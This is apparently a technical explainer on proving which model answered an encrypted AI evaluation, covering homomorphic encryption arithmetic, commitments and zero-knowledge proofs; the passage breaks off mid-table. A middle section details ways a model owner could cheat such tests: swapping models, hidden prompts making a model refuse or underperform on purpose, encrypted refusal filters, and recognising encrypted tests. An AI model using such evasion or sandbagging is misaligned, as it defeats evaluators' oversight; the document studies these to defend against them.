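# Proving which model answered an encrypted test: integrity in homomorphic model evaluation and verifiable fully homomorphic encryption

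## How an encrypted model test works, and what it leaves unproved

Homomorphic model evaluation tests an AI model on questions that stay encrypted throughout. The evaluator encrypts the questions and sends them to the model owner, who holds the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it answers. The owner runs the model on the encrypted questions and returns encrypted answers, which only the evaluator has the key to read. This lets the evaluator test the model without seeing its weights or showing the owner the questions. The method uses fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets anyone compute on encrypted data and obtain an encrypted result without the secret key.

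The encryption hides the test, but it gives no evidence about which model produced the answers, or whether a model produced them at all. The missing guarantee, which cryptographers call integrity, is that the result came from the agreed function applied to the agreed inputs and weights. In verifiable fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the result comes with evidence of integrity that the evaluator can check. Integrity matters most when other people, such as regulators or customers, rely on the score without seeing the questions or the weights.

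### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators keep their tests secret because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested, a problem known as benchmark contamination. Model owners keep their weights secret because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that high-stakes external tests previously required either the evaluator to hand over the questions or the company to hand over the weights. When the evaluator handed over the questions, the safeguards were contracts and a promise not to log the prompts.

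In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter proprietary models, in which the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the set-up. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, tested the model first, using unreleased prompts from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. PySyft, the software of the nonprofit OpenMined, handled the submission, approval and running of each side's confidential material. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried a similar arrangement in 2024, but they used an old public model, GPT-2, and part of a public biology dataset, so neither side had anything secret to protect.

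NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that meet the security needs of both AI developers and data owners. In medicine, the evaluator needs to keep patient records secret. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* on a service that tests diagnostic models on patient records without exposing the records or the model's code.

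The August pilot ran in GPU enclaves on Google Cloud rather than under FHE. An enclave is a form of trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a chip that can certify which program it ran. Prompts and weights are both readable inside the enclave, so their secrecy depends on the hardware, which in this case was in Google's cloud while Google's own model was being tested. FHE removes that dependence because the questions stay encrypted on the model owner's side. However, an FHE computation returns a ciphertext with no certificate showing which program produced it.

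### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

An FHE scheme begins with a secret key. In the schemes used for model evaluation, the key is typically a polynomial S whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, which the evaluator draws at random and keeps private. The arithmetic uses the set R_q = Z_q[Y]/(Y^N + 1), which contains polynomials with N coefficients, where N is usually 2^13 (8,192) or more. Each coefficient is a remainder after division by a large number q, called the modulus. Y^N is treated as −1, so the product of two polynomials also has N coefficients.

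Ko (2025), in *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, gives the recipe for encrypting a message M, itself a polynomial whose coefficients are numbers below some much smaller modulus t. The evaluator draws a random polynomial A, the mask, and a polynomial E with small random coefficients, the noise. With the scaling factor Δ set to about q/t, the evaluator then computes

B = A·S + Δ·M + E (mod q)

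and the pair (A, B) is the ciphertext. To decrypt, the evaluator subtracts A·S from B, which leaves Δ·M + E, rounds every coefficient to the nearest multiple of Δ, and divides by Δ. The rounding removes the noise as long as each of its coefficients is smaller than Δ/2. Beyond that limit the rounding goes to the wrong multiple and the message comes out garbled. The noise is there for security. Without it, anyone who knew a few messages and their ciphertexts could solve for S with ordinary linear algebra.

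Adding two ciphertexts part by part gives (A₁ + A₂, B₁ + B₂), which decrypts to M₁ + M₂ and has noise equal to the sum of the two original noises. Adding a known number c means adding Δ·c to B and leaving A unchanged, which does not affect the noise. Multiplying by a known number c means multiplying both parts by c, which also multiplies the noise by c. The model owner has the unencrypted weights, so these three operations are enough to compute any linear layer of a neural network.

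Multiplying two ciphertexts by each other is harder, and a network needs it as soon as it applies a nonlinear function, such as a square, to an encrypted value. The product of the two decryption formulas is

(B₁ − A₁·S)(B₂ − A₂·S) = B₁B₂ − (A₁B₂ + A₂B₁)·S + A₁A₂·S².

The ciphertext now has three parts instead of two, one of them tied to S², and the message is at scale Δ² instead of Δ. Relinearisation folds the S² part back into a pair using an evaluation key, which is an encryption of S² that the evaluator gives out in advance. Rescaling divides by Δ and rounds. When a ciphertext has no room left for further multiplications, bootstrapping refreshes it by running most of the decryption procedure under encryption. These operations, called ciphertext maintenance, keep the ciphertext small and its noise low without changing the encrypted message. Bootstrapping takes so much computation that designers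 usually avoid it and fix in advance how many multiplications in a row the ciphertexts must support, according to *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023).

Much of the difficulty of proving an FHE computation comes from maintenance. Maintenance involves rounding, which is neither an addition nor a multiplication, and standard proof systems handle few other operations efficiently. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026) identifies the size of the objects as another difficulty. A single element of R_q can take 100 to 600 kilobytes, and a ciphertext contains two.

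Using such a large ciphertext for one number would be wasteful, so packing puts thousands of numbers into the same polynomial, each in its own slot (up to N of them, or N/2 in the CKKS scheme). One addition or multiplication of ciphertexts then acts on all the slots at once. Rotation moves values between slots so that they can be summed.

The scheme families differ mainly in the kind of number that they encrypt:

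- BGV and BFV compute exactly on integers modulo t, with packing.
- CKKS computes approximately on real numbers, also with packing, and leaves a little noise in the result as a rounding error.
- TFHE encrypts single small values, and its bootstrapping applies a look-up table while it refreshes the ciphertext, which makes arbitrary functions easy and large volumes of data slow.

### An honest run of a one-layer model

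For example, a one-layer model could compute y = w·x + b, where the weights are w = (2, −1) and the constant term, called the bias, is b = 1. If the secret test question is x = (5, 3), the model's true answer is 2·5 − 3 + 1 = 8.

To keep the numbers readable, this example replaces each polynomial with a single number and uses q = 10,000, Δ = 100 and the secret key s = 7. Anyone could find such a key by trying every possibility, but the algebra is the same as in a real scheme.

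The evaluator encrypts 5 with the mask 1234 and the noise 3. The second part of the ciphertext is 1234·7 + 500 + 3 = 9141, so the ciphertext is (1234, 9141). To encrypt 3, the evaluator draws the mask 4321 and the noise −2. The second part is then 4321·7 + 300 − 2 = 30,545, which is 545 modulo 10,000, so the ciphertext is (4321, 545). The evaluator sends both ciphertexts to the model owner.

The model owner doubles the first pair, subtracts the second, and adds 100·1 to the second part of the result for the bias. The first parts give 2·1234 − 4321 = −1853, which is 8147 modulo 10,000. The second parts give 2·9141 − 545 + 100 = 17,837, which is 7837 modulo 10,000. The model owner returns (8147, 7837).

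The evaluator computes 7837 − 8147·7 and gets 808 modulo 10,000. Rounded to the nearest hundred and divided by 100, that is 8.

| Step | What the evaluator can read | What the model owner can read |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the key | s = 7 | q = 10,000 and Δ = 100 |
| Encrypting the question | x = (5, 3) and the two noises | (1234, 9141) and (4321, 545) |
| Running the model | nothing yet | w = (2, −1), b = 1 and the result (8147, 7837) |
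| Decrypting the answer | 808, hence y = 8 | nothing, unless the evaluator publishes the answer |

The extra 8 in 808 is the accumulated noise, 2·3 + 2, which is well under the limit of 50. With a first weight of 20, the noise would have been 62. The evaluator would then have rounded 9862 to 9900 and read 99 instead of the correct 98, with nothing to indicate the error.

In a packed version, the evaluator sends one ciphertext with 5 and 3 in neighbouring slots. The model owner multiplies the slots by 2 and −1, rotates a copy of the result by one position, adds the copy to the result and then adds the bias.

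The last row of the table slightly overstates the model owner's secrecy. The evaluator chose the masks 1234 and 4321 and gets 8147 back, so it knows that w₁·1234 + w₂·4321 equals 8147 modulo 10,000. The noise gives a second equation, 3w₁ − 2w₂ = 8. The only small whole numbers that fit both are 2 and −1, and the answer, 8, then also reveals the bias. Circuit privacy prevents this by requiring that the returned ciphertext reveal nothing about the function or the weights beyond the answer. One way to achieve it is noise flooding, in which the model owner adds a fresh encryption of zero with much larger noise before sending the result. Viand and colleagues think that the noise in a result usually reveals little in practice. That may be fair for a deep computation, but it fits poorly for a linear layer returned without such protection, because the first part of the ciphertext is a plain weighted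 sum of masks that the evaluator already knows.

### Malleability

The arithmetic didn't force the model owner to apply 2, −1 and 1. The owner can raise the answer by one, without knowing what it is, by adding another 100 to the second part of the result. The result is then (8147, 7937), which decrypts to 9. The owner can also ignore the question and return (0, 900), which decrypts to 9 as well.

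This property is called malleability, and it means that anyone can turn a ciphertext into a different valid ciphertext whose message is related to the original in a known way. Most everyday encryption includes a check that detects any change to the ciphertext. FHE, at least in its plain form, cannot include such a check, because computing on ciphertexts requires that the sum of two ciphertexts also be valid. The same malleability that lets the model owner apply the agreed weights also lets them apply any others and so answer the test with a different model, which is called model substitution. Even a correct answer proves little on its own about which model was used, since the weights (1, 1) with a bias of 0 also turn (5, 3) into 8.

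FHE does not protect users against this by default. ISO's draft international standard, *Information security — Fully homomorphic encryption — Part 1*, treats whether the function was computed correctly as out of scope.

Cryptographic papers call the model owner the server, and for most of the field's history they have usually assumed that it is honest-but-curious, meaning that it carries out every step as agreed but tries to learn what it can from the data it processes. A malicious server, by contrast, may depart arbitrarily from the agreed steps. Viand and colleagues accept the milder assumption for some uses, such as when trusted institutions compute on their own data or a firm encrypts mainly to satisfy a regulation. A web summary of the work, also titled *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, notes that the assumption also excludes programming errors and temporary break-ins at an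 otherwise trustworthy server.

The milder assumption, that the server follows every instruction, fits a model test poorly. The model owner has a stake in the score, and an evaluator who could trust the owner that far could nearly as well send the questions unencrypted and ask the owner to delete them. The evaluator should therefore plan for a malicious server. Such a server can corrupt the score, and it can sometimes recover the secret key by returning deliberately broken ciphertexts and watching how the evaluator reacts.

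### Commitments and proofs

Before anyone can prove that the right weights produced an answer, the model owner has to fix which weights are the right ones. The owner does this with a commitment, a short value computed from the weights and some random data and published before the test. A good commitment is hiding, meaning that nobody can learn the weights from it, and binding, meaning that the owner cannot later present different weights that match it.

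The other ingredient is a proof, which here would show that y = f(x, w) while keeping w hidden. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short, single-message proof that takes less work to check than repeating the computation would. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must possess the hidden values, not just show that such values exist. Many SNARKs are also zero-knowledge, but some are not, so a model owner who wants to keep the weights secret needs one that is.

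Two requirements apply to any such scheme. Completeness means that the verifier accepts every honest result. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ grows. For verifiable FHE, Viand and colleagues write the forbidden event as

Verify accepts, and Dec(c_y) ≠ f(x),

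where c_y is the returned ciphertext, Dec is decryption and Verify is the evaluator's check.

That definition suits a customer who rents a computer to run a known function. A model test is a two-party computation in which the server also contributes a secret input, so the definition has to change. Viand and colleagues replace the second condition with "no w exists such that Dec(c_y) = f(x, w)". For the one-layer model, this condition barely constrains the server, because the weights (0, 0) and the bias y produce any answer y the model owner wants to give. The owner can therefore supply a valid proof for any answer. The proof becomes useful when the statement being proved includes the commitment, so that the returned ciphertext must encrypt f(x, w) for the same w that the model owner committed to before the test.

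Proofs also differ in who can check them. A proof over ciphertexts covers the homomorphic operations (additions, multiplications and maintenance steps) that turned the encrypted question into the encrypted answer. It can be publicly verifiable, meaning that anyone with the ciphertexts and the proof can check it. For a proof under encryption, the model owner homomorphically computes a proof about the hidden values, so the proof is also a ciphertext. This can be faster, but Cascudo and colleagues note that the proof must be decrypted before it can be checked, so only the holder of the secret key can check it, a property called designated verifiability.

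Viand and colleagues regard designated verifiability as the natural choice for FHE because, they argue, nobody gains from verifying a result they cannot decrypt. This reasoning suits a customer with a private query better than it suits a safety score, since most people who rely on the score don't hold the key and would have to take the evaluator's word that the check succeeded. A publicly verifiable proof would let them check the encrypted answer themselves, but the evaluator would still decrypt and grade it in private. For proofs that need the key, Cascudo and colleagues mention a partial remedy in which the key holder runs the check and then publishes a zero-knowledge proof of having run it correctly.

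## Listing what the model owner could change

Before choosing a method of proof, the evaluator needs to know what the proof has to rule out. In an encrypted test, the evaluator sees little besides the decrypted answers, and many causes can produce the same answers. Some involve dishonesty by the owner, while others are changes that any owner must make before a model can run under FHE.

The owner might substitute a stronger model to get a high score on a test of medical knowledge, or a weaker one to get a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. They might also substitute a model that needs less computation, to save money. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fairly small language model took 366 seconds on a high-end GPU to process one encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of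 words).

### What a dishonest owner could do

The simplest deviation is to run a different model. The clearest evidence of this comes from unencrypted commercial services. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to provide access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. They found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and they audited three of the services, testing eight models at each. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a service a set of chosen questions and measures how much its answers differ from those of known models.

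Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (45.83%) failed this identity check, and three more matched the right model only at an unusually large distance. Two services that advertised GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. One apparent swap was an upgrade, from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5. The researchers also tested LLMmap on six services they built themselves, three honest and three dishonest, and it gave the right verdict 96% of the time. They still treat a match as supporting evidence, not proof. The study covers resellers, so it isn't evidence that developers swap models during official tests.

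Scores alone would not have reliably shown which model was answering. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" matched Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 42.93% on the science benchmark GPQA, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. The difference is much clearer on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, where Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scores 14.44%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on medical questions fell from 83.82% at Google's own service to about 37% at all three resellers, although LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash each time.

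These checks worked because the researchers could compare the resellers with the official services. In a double-blind test, the owner is usually the official source, and the evaluator has no copy of the weights. Small changes are also hard to detect from a model's text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested quantisation, which cuts costs by rounding a model's weights. They trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing.

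An owner can also use a substitute model on only some questions. Encryption prevents them from choosing questions by subject, but they can choose at random or by position in the queue. If the real model would score 60% and the substitute 80%, using the substitute on a quarter of the questions raises the expected score to 65%. On a test of 200 questions, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so the 5-point rise would not stand out from chance variation.

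*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method for detecting such mixtures from text. It measures how improbable each response is under the claimed model, adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, and counts the responses that remain unusually improbable. The adjustment is needed because honest providers also change settings, such as how randomly the model picks its words. With 200 requests and a tenth of the responses from a substitute, the method caught the main substitute between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the settings. Under one set of conditions, it never caught a mixture containing the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests. The researchers constructed these mixtures, so the results don't show how often providers cheat. The method requires the claimed model's weights, which the evaluator doesn't have.

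More crudely, the owner can skip the model and return a constant answer. *NANOZK*, which presents a system for proving language model outputs, lists cached responses among the substitutions that users cannot detect. Under FHE the owner can't look up the cached response that fits a question, but they can encrypt any answer or resend an encrypted answer from an earlier question. The evaluator would soon notice identical answers on a varied test. But if every request on the test is harmful, a constant refusal gets a perfect score, so the evaluator should include harmless requests that the model ought to answer.

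The owner could also leave the model unchanged and put fixed instructions before each question, telling it to refuse more often or to do badly on purpose. Encryption does little to prevent this, because the owner knows the instructions and doesn't need to read the question. Earlier FHE work that Fan and colleagues build on already puts a fixed prefix before each encrypted prompt to keep the model's internal values small, and computes the prefix's effect in advance. Hidden instructions could go in the same place.

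A filter takes more work, since it has to react to a question that the owner can't read. The owner could compute a danger score g(x) between 0 and 1 under encryption and return

(1 − g(x))·f(x) + g(x)·r,

where f(x) is the model's answer and r is a refusal. The evaluator would see a model that seems safer than it is. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recorded a difference of this kind with one method of disguising harmful requests. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash received a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the resellers' versions received about 0.67. The researchers could not establish the cause.

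### What an honest owner has to change

Even an owner who follows every instruction can't run the original model. CKKS, the usual scheme for encrypted neural networks, can only add, multiply and rotate. The owner therefore has to replace functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, with polynomials. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, write the result as

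f_CKKS(x) = f(x) + e_π(x) + e_CKKS(x).

Here f is the original network, e_π is the error from the polynomials and e_CKKS is the error from the encryption. The polynomial error is the same every time for a given input, while the encryption error is random.

Each polynomial is accurate only within a range the designer chooses. For example, the best quadratic approximation to ReLU between −1 and 1 is x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16, with an error of at most 1/16 in that range. At x = 10 it gives about 55 instead of 10, and at x = −10 it gives about 45 instead of 0. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) notes that a polynomial of degree 14 fits ReLU closely between −1 and 1, but such approximations can be wrong by any amount outside their range. Widening the range may require the degree to grow at least in proportion to the width, and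 polynomials of higher degree take longer to compute.

Designers usually set the ranges by running sample data through the network. Kern and colleagues did this for a handwritten-digit classifier with one standard dataset, MNIST, then gave it digits from another, USPS. Without any tampering, 5.18% of the new digits pushed some internal value out of range. They also searched for small rotations and additions of noise that would cause the same failure in a deeper network for classifying photographs, and succeeded with 46.7% of the images. Such an overflow usually turns the result into garbage, and nobody can detect it until the evaluator decrypts the answer.

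Secret tests are especially exposed to this problem, since the owner can't use their questions to set the ranges. Kern and colleagues' remedy is to calculate ranges that provably hold for every permitted input. This removed the overflows, but in the deeper network it lowered accuracy on the standard test from 77.28% to 75.13%.

The average damage to a language model can be small. Fan and colleagues found that replacing the nonlinear functions in Llama-3-8B with polynomials raised its perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79 in an unencrypted run on 1,016 tokens. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

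But perplexity may not reveal changes that matter to a safety evaluator. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, simulated the errors of several private-inference methods by adding equivalent noise to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With noise matched to NEXUS, an FHE method, the model complied with 21.15% of harmful requests, up from 0.19%. Perplexity also rose, from 8.05 to 12.93, so general damage to the model might explain the result. But another shortcut, setting the smallest quarter of certain internal values to zero, raised harmful compliance to 28.85% with perplexity almost unchanged at 8.09. An honest owner's converted model could therefore fail a safety test that the original would pass.

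Longer answers add another source of error. Under FHE, each word the model picks stays encrypted, so the model can't look it up in its vocabulary table before going on to the next. Instead, it takes a weighted sum over the whole table, with nearly all the weight on the chosen entry. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (Rho, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the small leftover weights mix in unrelated words and that the errors build up. In its example, a reply to "Please introduce yourself" starts with a few phrases about Moscow, then repeats the letters "MS" over and over. An evaluator could easily mistake that for sabotage. The researchers reduce the problem by reordering the vocabulary so that neighbouring entries have similar meanings.

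### Separating approximation from substitution

The size of a difference between models' outputs does not reliably show whether the owner was honest. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) compared models' logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to every possible next token, and summed the absolute differences over three positions. The total was at most 10.91 when the same model was rerun, at least 471 after a single step of further training, and at least 3,499 after 8-bit quantisation.

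The honest reruns behind that gap involved no polynomial approximation. With approximation, an honest FHE version could plausibly differ from the original by as much as a quantised one does. For the Llama model in the quantisation experiment, the difference of 3,499 is a total over about 385,000 scores, or only about 0.009 per score on average. Fan and colleagues allow errors of up to about 0.02 in one of the functions they approximate in every layer.

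A more useful criterion is whether the two sides agreed to the change. An undisclosed change is a substitution, even if its effect is small. If the owner discloses the polynomials and their ranges beforehand and uses them for every question, the converted model is the model under test. The score belongs to that version and may not apply to the version that customers use. To help check whether it does, the owner can run both versions unencrypted on public questions and report any differences, including in refusals.

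### Why encrypted tests are easy to recognise

Cai and colleagues describe benchmark evasion, in which the model owner compares incoming questions with known benchmarks, sends likely test questions to the genuine model and sends the rest to a cheaper one. Encryption stops the owner from recognising a question by its content.

However, encryption probably makes the test as a whole easier to recognise. If customers send ordinary text, a request that arrives as ciphertexts, comes with its own evaluation keys and needs a specially converted model is almost certainly a test. The owner can answer all such requests with a different model without knowing what they contain. This is an inference from how the system works, not a documented case.

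The argument would be weaker if many customers sent encrypted requests in the same format. Even then, each client has its own keys, so the evaluator would need an account that the owner couldn't link to the evaluator. The evaluator could also send less sensitive questions to the ordinary service and compare the answers with those from the encrypted test. A large discrepancy would be suspicious, although approximation might explain part of it. It would help more if the owner had fixed the weights before knowing about the test and could show that it uses the same weights to serve customers.

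### Why a proof of correct evaluation is not enough

When the weights are private, verifiable FHE as Viand and colleagues define it guarantees only that some w exists with Dec(c_y) = f(x, w). The owner can choose a new w for every question, so verifiable FHE does not exclude all of these deviations.

In the one-layer example, the agreed model was y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, and its answer to the question (5, 3) was 8. If the owner instead uses weights w = (0, 0) and bias b = 4, multiplying both ciphertexts by zero gives (0, 0). Adding 100·4 to the second part then gives (0, 400), which decrypts to 4.

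The zero in the first part might make the evaluator suspicious, but the owner can hide it by adding an encryption of zero. An honest owner would do the same to protect the weights. If the evaluator's public key includes (2500, 7506), an encryption of zero with noise 6, the owner can return (2500, 7906). The evaluator computes 7906 − 2500·7, which is 406 modulo 10,000, and again reads 4.

| Question | Agreed model's answer | Answer with w = (0, 0) and b = 4 | Does a valid proof exist? |
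|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 8 | 4 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 4 | yes |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 4 | yes |

In every row, the owner can truthfully prove that they evaluated the function correctly, because they did multiply the inputs by their weights and add their bias. Zero knowledge prevents the evaluator from seeing that these weights are zeros. The owner can do the same with any network whose last layer adds a bias, by setting that layer's other weights to zero and using the desired answer as the bias.

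Viand and colleagues describe this as a gap between circuit-level correctness, meaning that the server carried out the specified operations, and application-level correctness, meaning that the result is what the user wanted. In their example of a private database search, the server could remove certain Wikipedia articles, search the rest and prove that the search was correct. Hardware attestation doesn't close this gap by itself. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024), which relies on attestation by commodity hardware, defines its guarantee at the circuit level.

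If both sides have agreed on the architecture and the polynomials, a circuit-level proof prevents the owner from adding a filter as an extra step, skipping a layer or using different polynomials. The owner can still change the weights, either for the whole test or from one question to the next. They may also be able to fit a smaller model inside the agreed architecture by setting the unused weights to zero. If the owner wants to keep the architecture secret too, Viand and colleagues suggest a universal circuit, which takes the actual circuit as a further private input, but they expect this to require too much computation in most cases. To rule out a change of weights, the proof has to refer to the commitment.

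## Committing to the weights and tying each answer to them

The owner ties the whole test to one model by publishing the commitment before the test and proving, with each answer, that they used the committed weights. Viand and colleagues propose this for a customer who tries a private model on questions with known answers before sending it real ones. Otherwise, the server could pass the trial with a good model and then switch to a worse one without the customer noticing.

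They add the requirement to the definition of verifiable FHE as an input predicate, a condition φ on the server's private input w. The value φ(w) is 1 if the input is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. A sound scheme must then make the following event practically impossible:

Verify accepts, and either the decrypted answer is wrong or φ(w) = 0.

For a model test, φ(w) = 1 could mean that w matches the published commitment, that every weight lies within an agreed range, or both. The two sides could instead build the check into the model function f, but then the owner would have to run the check under FHE, and doing so could interfere with circuit privacy. With a separate predicate, the owner proves a statement about weights they already hold unencrypted.

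### The procedure

1. The two sides agree on a public function f. It covers the number and size of the layers, the polynomials that replace the nonlinear functions, the FHE parameters and the order of the ciphertext maintenance.
2. The owner converts the model's weights into the whole numbers that the FHE computation uses. These encoded weights are w.
3. The owner draws a random value r and publishes the commitment C = Com(w; r). The evaluator sends no test ciphertexts until it has C.
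4. The evaluator sends an encrypted question c_x. The owner returns an encrypted answer c_y and a proof.
5. The evaluator checks the proof against f, C, c_y and its own copy of c_x, and decrypts the answer only if the check succeeds.

In each proof, the owner shows that they know a w and an r for which

C = Com(w; r), c_y = Eval(f, c_x, w) and w ∈ W.

Eval is the homomorphic computation and W is the set of allowed weights. The first condition is the predicate that ties the answer to the commitment, and the last two come from Viand and colleagues' general construction for private server inputs.

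### What each condition prevents

Suppose the owner of the one-layer model has committed to the agreed weights (2, −1) and bias 1. The evaluator sends the encrypted question (5, 3), and the owner again tries to answer 4 instead of 8 by using weights (0, 0) and bias 4. These values satisfy the second condition but not the first, because the owner cannot find any r that makes C a commitment to them. If the owner uses the committed weights and bias in the proof instead, the second condition fails, because they produce an encryption of 8.

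The owner must prove knowledge of w and r because proving only that such values exist would show very little. For example, in a Pedersen commitment, one of the standard types, the owner commits to a single weight w by computing C = g^w · h^r modulo a large prime, where g and h are public numbers. With the toy values g = 2 and h = 3 and the prime 23, committing to the weight 2 with r = 5 gives 2² · 3⁵ = 972, which is 6 modulo 23. But 2⁰ · 3⁸ = 6,561 is also 6 modulo 23, so the same commitment opens to the weight 0 with r = 8.

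Every possible weight has an opening like this, so C reveals nothing about the real one. A proof that suitable values exist would therefore succeed for any substituted weights, whereas a proof of knowledge succeeds only if the owner has an opening. At realistic sizes, there is no known practical way to find a second opening if nobody knows which power of g equals h.

The second condition connects the weights to the answer. Without it, the owner could prove that they know the committed weights and then return (0, 900), the made-up ciphertext that decrypts to 9. The evaluator must also check the proof against the c_x it sent. Otherwise the owner could resend an earlier answer along with its proof, which would still be valid.

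This condition must allow for the noise that an honest owner adds to protect the weights. The owner's private values then include an encryption of zero, and the proof has to show that it does encrypt zero and that its noise is small. In the toy scheme, where Δ is 100, an owner who could add "noise" of 100 would raise the answer by one.

The range condition deals with weights that were too large from the start. If the noise in the toy ciphertexts is never more than 3 and both weights lie between −8 and 8, the noise in the result is at most 8·3 + 8·3 = 48, just below the limit of 50. An owner who committed to a first weight of 20 could satisfy the first two conditions and still return an answer that decrypts wrongly. Viand and colleagues point out that oversized inputs are likely to spoil the result, because designers usually leave little spare room for noise to save computation. They define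 W so that every allowed combination of question and weights gives a valid answer. But a range condition can't replace the commitment, because 0, 0 and 4 would all satisfy it.

The evaluator has to use a single C for the whole test. Otherwise, the owner can publish a new C with each answer, for example by committing to (0, 0) and 4 when question (5, 3) arrives. Timing also matters, because an owner who publishes C late may already know something about the test, such as its subject, and can choose a model to suit it.

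If the function f allows fixed instructions before each question, the owner should either disclose them or include them in w. Including them in w prevents the owner from changing them between questions, but the evaluator still won't know what they are.

### Hashes, trees and polynomials

The owner has to prove, as part of a larger proof, that C opens to w. The work this takes depends heavily on the type of commitment.

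The simplest commitment is a cryptographic hash of the weights and r, which is only a few dozen bytes long and quick to compute on an ordinary processor. But proving it was computed correctly takes a lot of computation, because standard hash functions mix individual bits, while most proof systems work with additions and multiplications of large numbers. SHA3-256, for example, reads its input in blocks of 136 bytes and performs 38,400 AND operations on each, or about 2,260 per 64-bit weight. Cryptographers have designed other hash functions that need fewer such operations.

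A Merkle tree applies a hash function to small groups of weights, then to pairs of the results, and so on until one value remains. With 1,024 groups, the owner can reveal one group and prove it belongs to the tree by supplying ten other hashes. This helps when a proof needs only a few weights. But when an answer depends on all the weights, the proof has to cover all 1,024 groups and the 1,023 hashes that combine them, so the tree saves nothing over a plain hash.

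Pedersen commitments avoid the bit operations, and anyone can combine them arithmetically without opening them. But if the owner commits to each weight separately, the list of commitments grows with the model.

A polynomial commitment has a fixed size and needs only simple arithmetic for each weight. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, use one in Arc, their system for auditing private machine learning. The owner treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and commits to the polynomial. For the one-layer model it is

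g(B) = 2B − B² + B³.

After the owner commits, the parties draw a random number β. They evaluate the polynomial at β using the weights actually used in the computation, and the owner proves that the committed polynomial has the same value there. If arithmetic is modulo 101 and β = 10, the agreed weights give 920 ≡ 11, while the substituted weights give 4·10³ = 4,000 ≡ 61, so the check fails.

The two polynomials have the same value at only three of the 101 possible points (0, 68 and 100). In general, two different polynomials built from d weights agree at no more than d points. Arc uses a 253-bit prime, so even for a model with 85 million weights, the wrong weights have only about one chance in 10^68 of passing. The owner must not know β in advance, or they could choose substitute weights that give the right value at that point.

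Each value of g(β) reveals one equation about the weights, so after three checks the evaluator could solve for all three numbers in the one-layer model. Arc prevents this by having the owner add a fresh random number to the polynomial before each check.

Polynomial commitments also need public parameters. The common KZG scheme, which Arc uses, generates them from a secret number that no one may keep. Anyone who still knows it can open a commitment to false values, so the model owner must not generate the parameters alone. Usually, many contributors generate them together in a ceremony, which is safe if at least one contributor destroys their share of the secret.

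### What the link costs

A commit-and-prove SNARK is a SNARK that also shows that some of the prover's private values match an outside commitment. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) found in *Artemis* that, in earlier methods, checking the commitment could take more than 90% of the prover's time.

Many of those methods recompute the commitment inside the proof. The Artemis system instead arranges the weights inside the proof to line up with the committed polynomial, then compares the two by evaluating them at a random point. For VGG, an image classifier, this reduced the overhead of the commitment check from a factor of 11.5 to 1.1. Artemis also works with polynomial commitments that need no secret set-up.

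These measurements are for proofs about unencrypted inference. Under FHE, the owner must prove a far larger computation with roughly the same weights, so the commitment should account for a smaller share of the total.

Leaving out the random value r saves time. According to Lycklama and colleagues, the proof toolkit EZKL does this and gets the link with almost no overhead, but the commitment no longer hides the weights properly. If the three weights in the one-layer model are whole numbers from −8 to 8, anyone could try all 4,913 possibilities. Billions of weights are too many to guess, but someone who suspects that a "new" model is an exact copy of a public one could confirm it by computing the public model's commitment and comparing the two.

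The Arc experiments compare three types of commitment. They use secure multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold random-looking shares of the data and compute on them together without any one computer seeing the data. The table gives the time to train four models on three computers over a local network, and the time each type of commitment added. The researchers extrapolated some of the longer times.

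| Model | Parameters | Secure training | Added by polynomial | Added by SHA3 hash | Added by Pedersen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income classifier | 3,000 | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| Digit classifier | 431,000 | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
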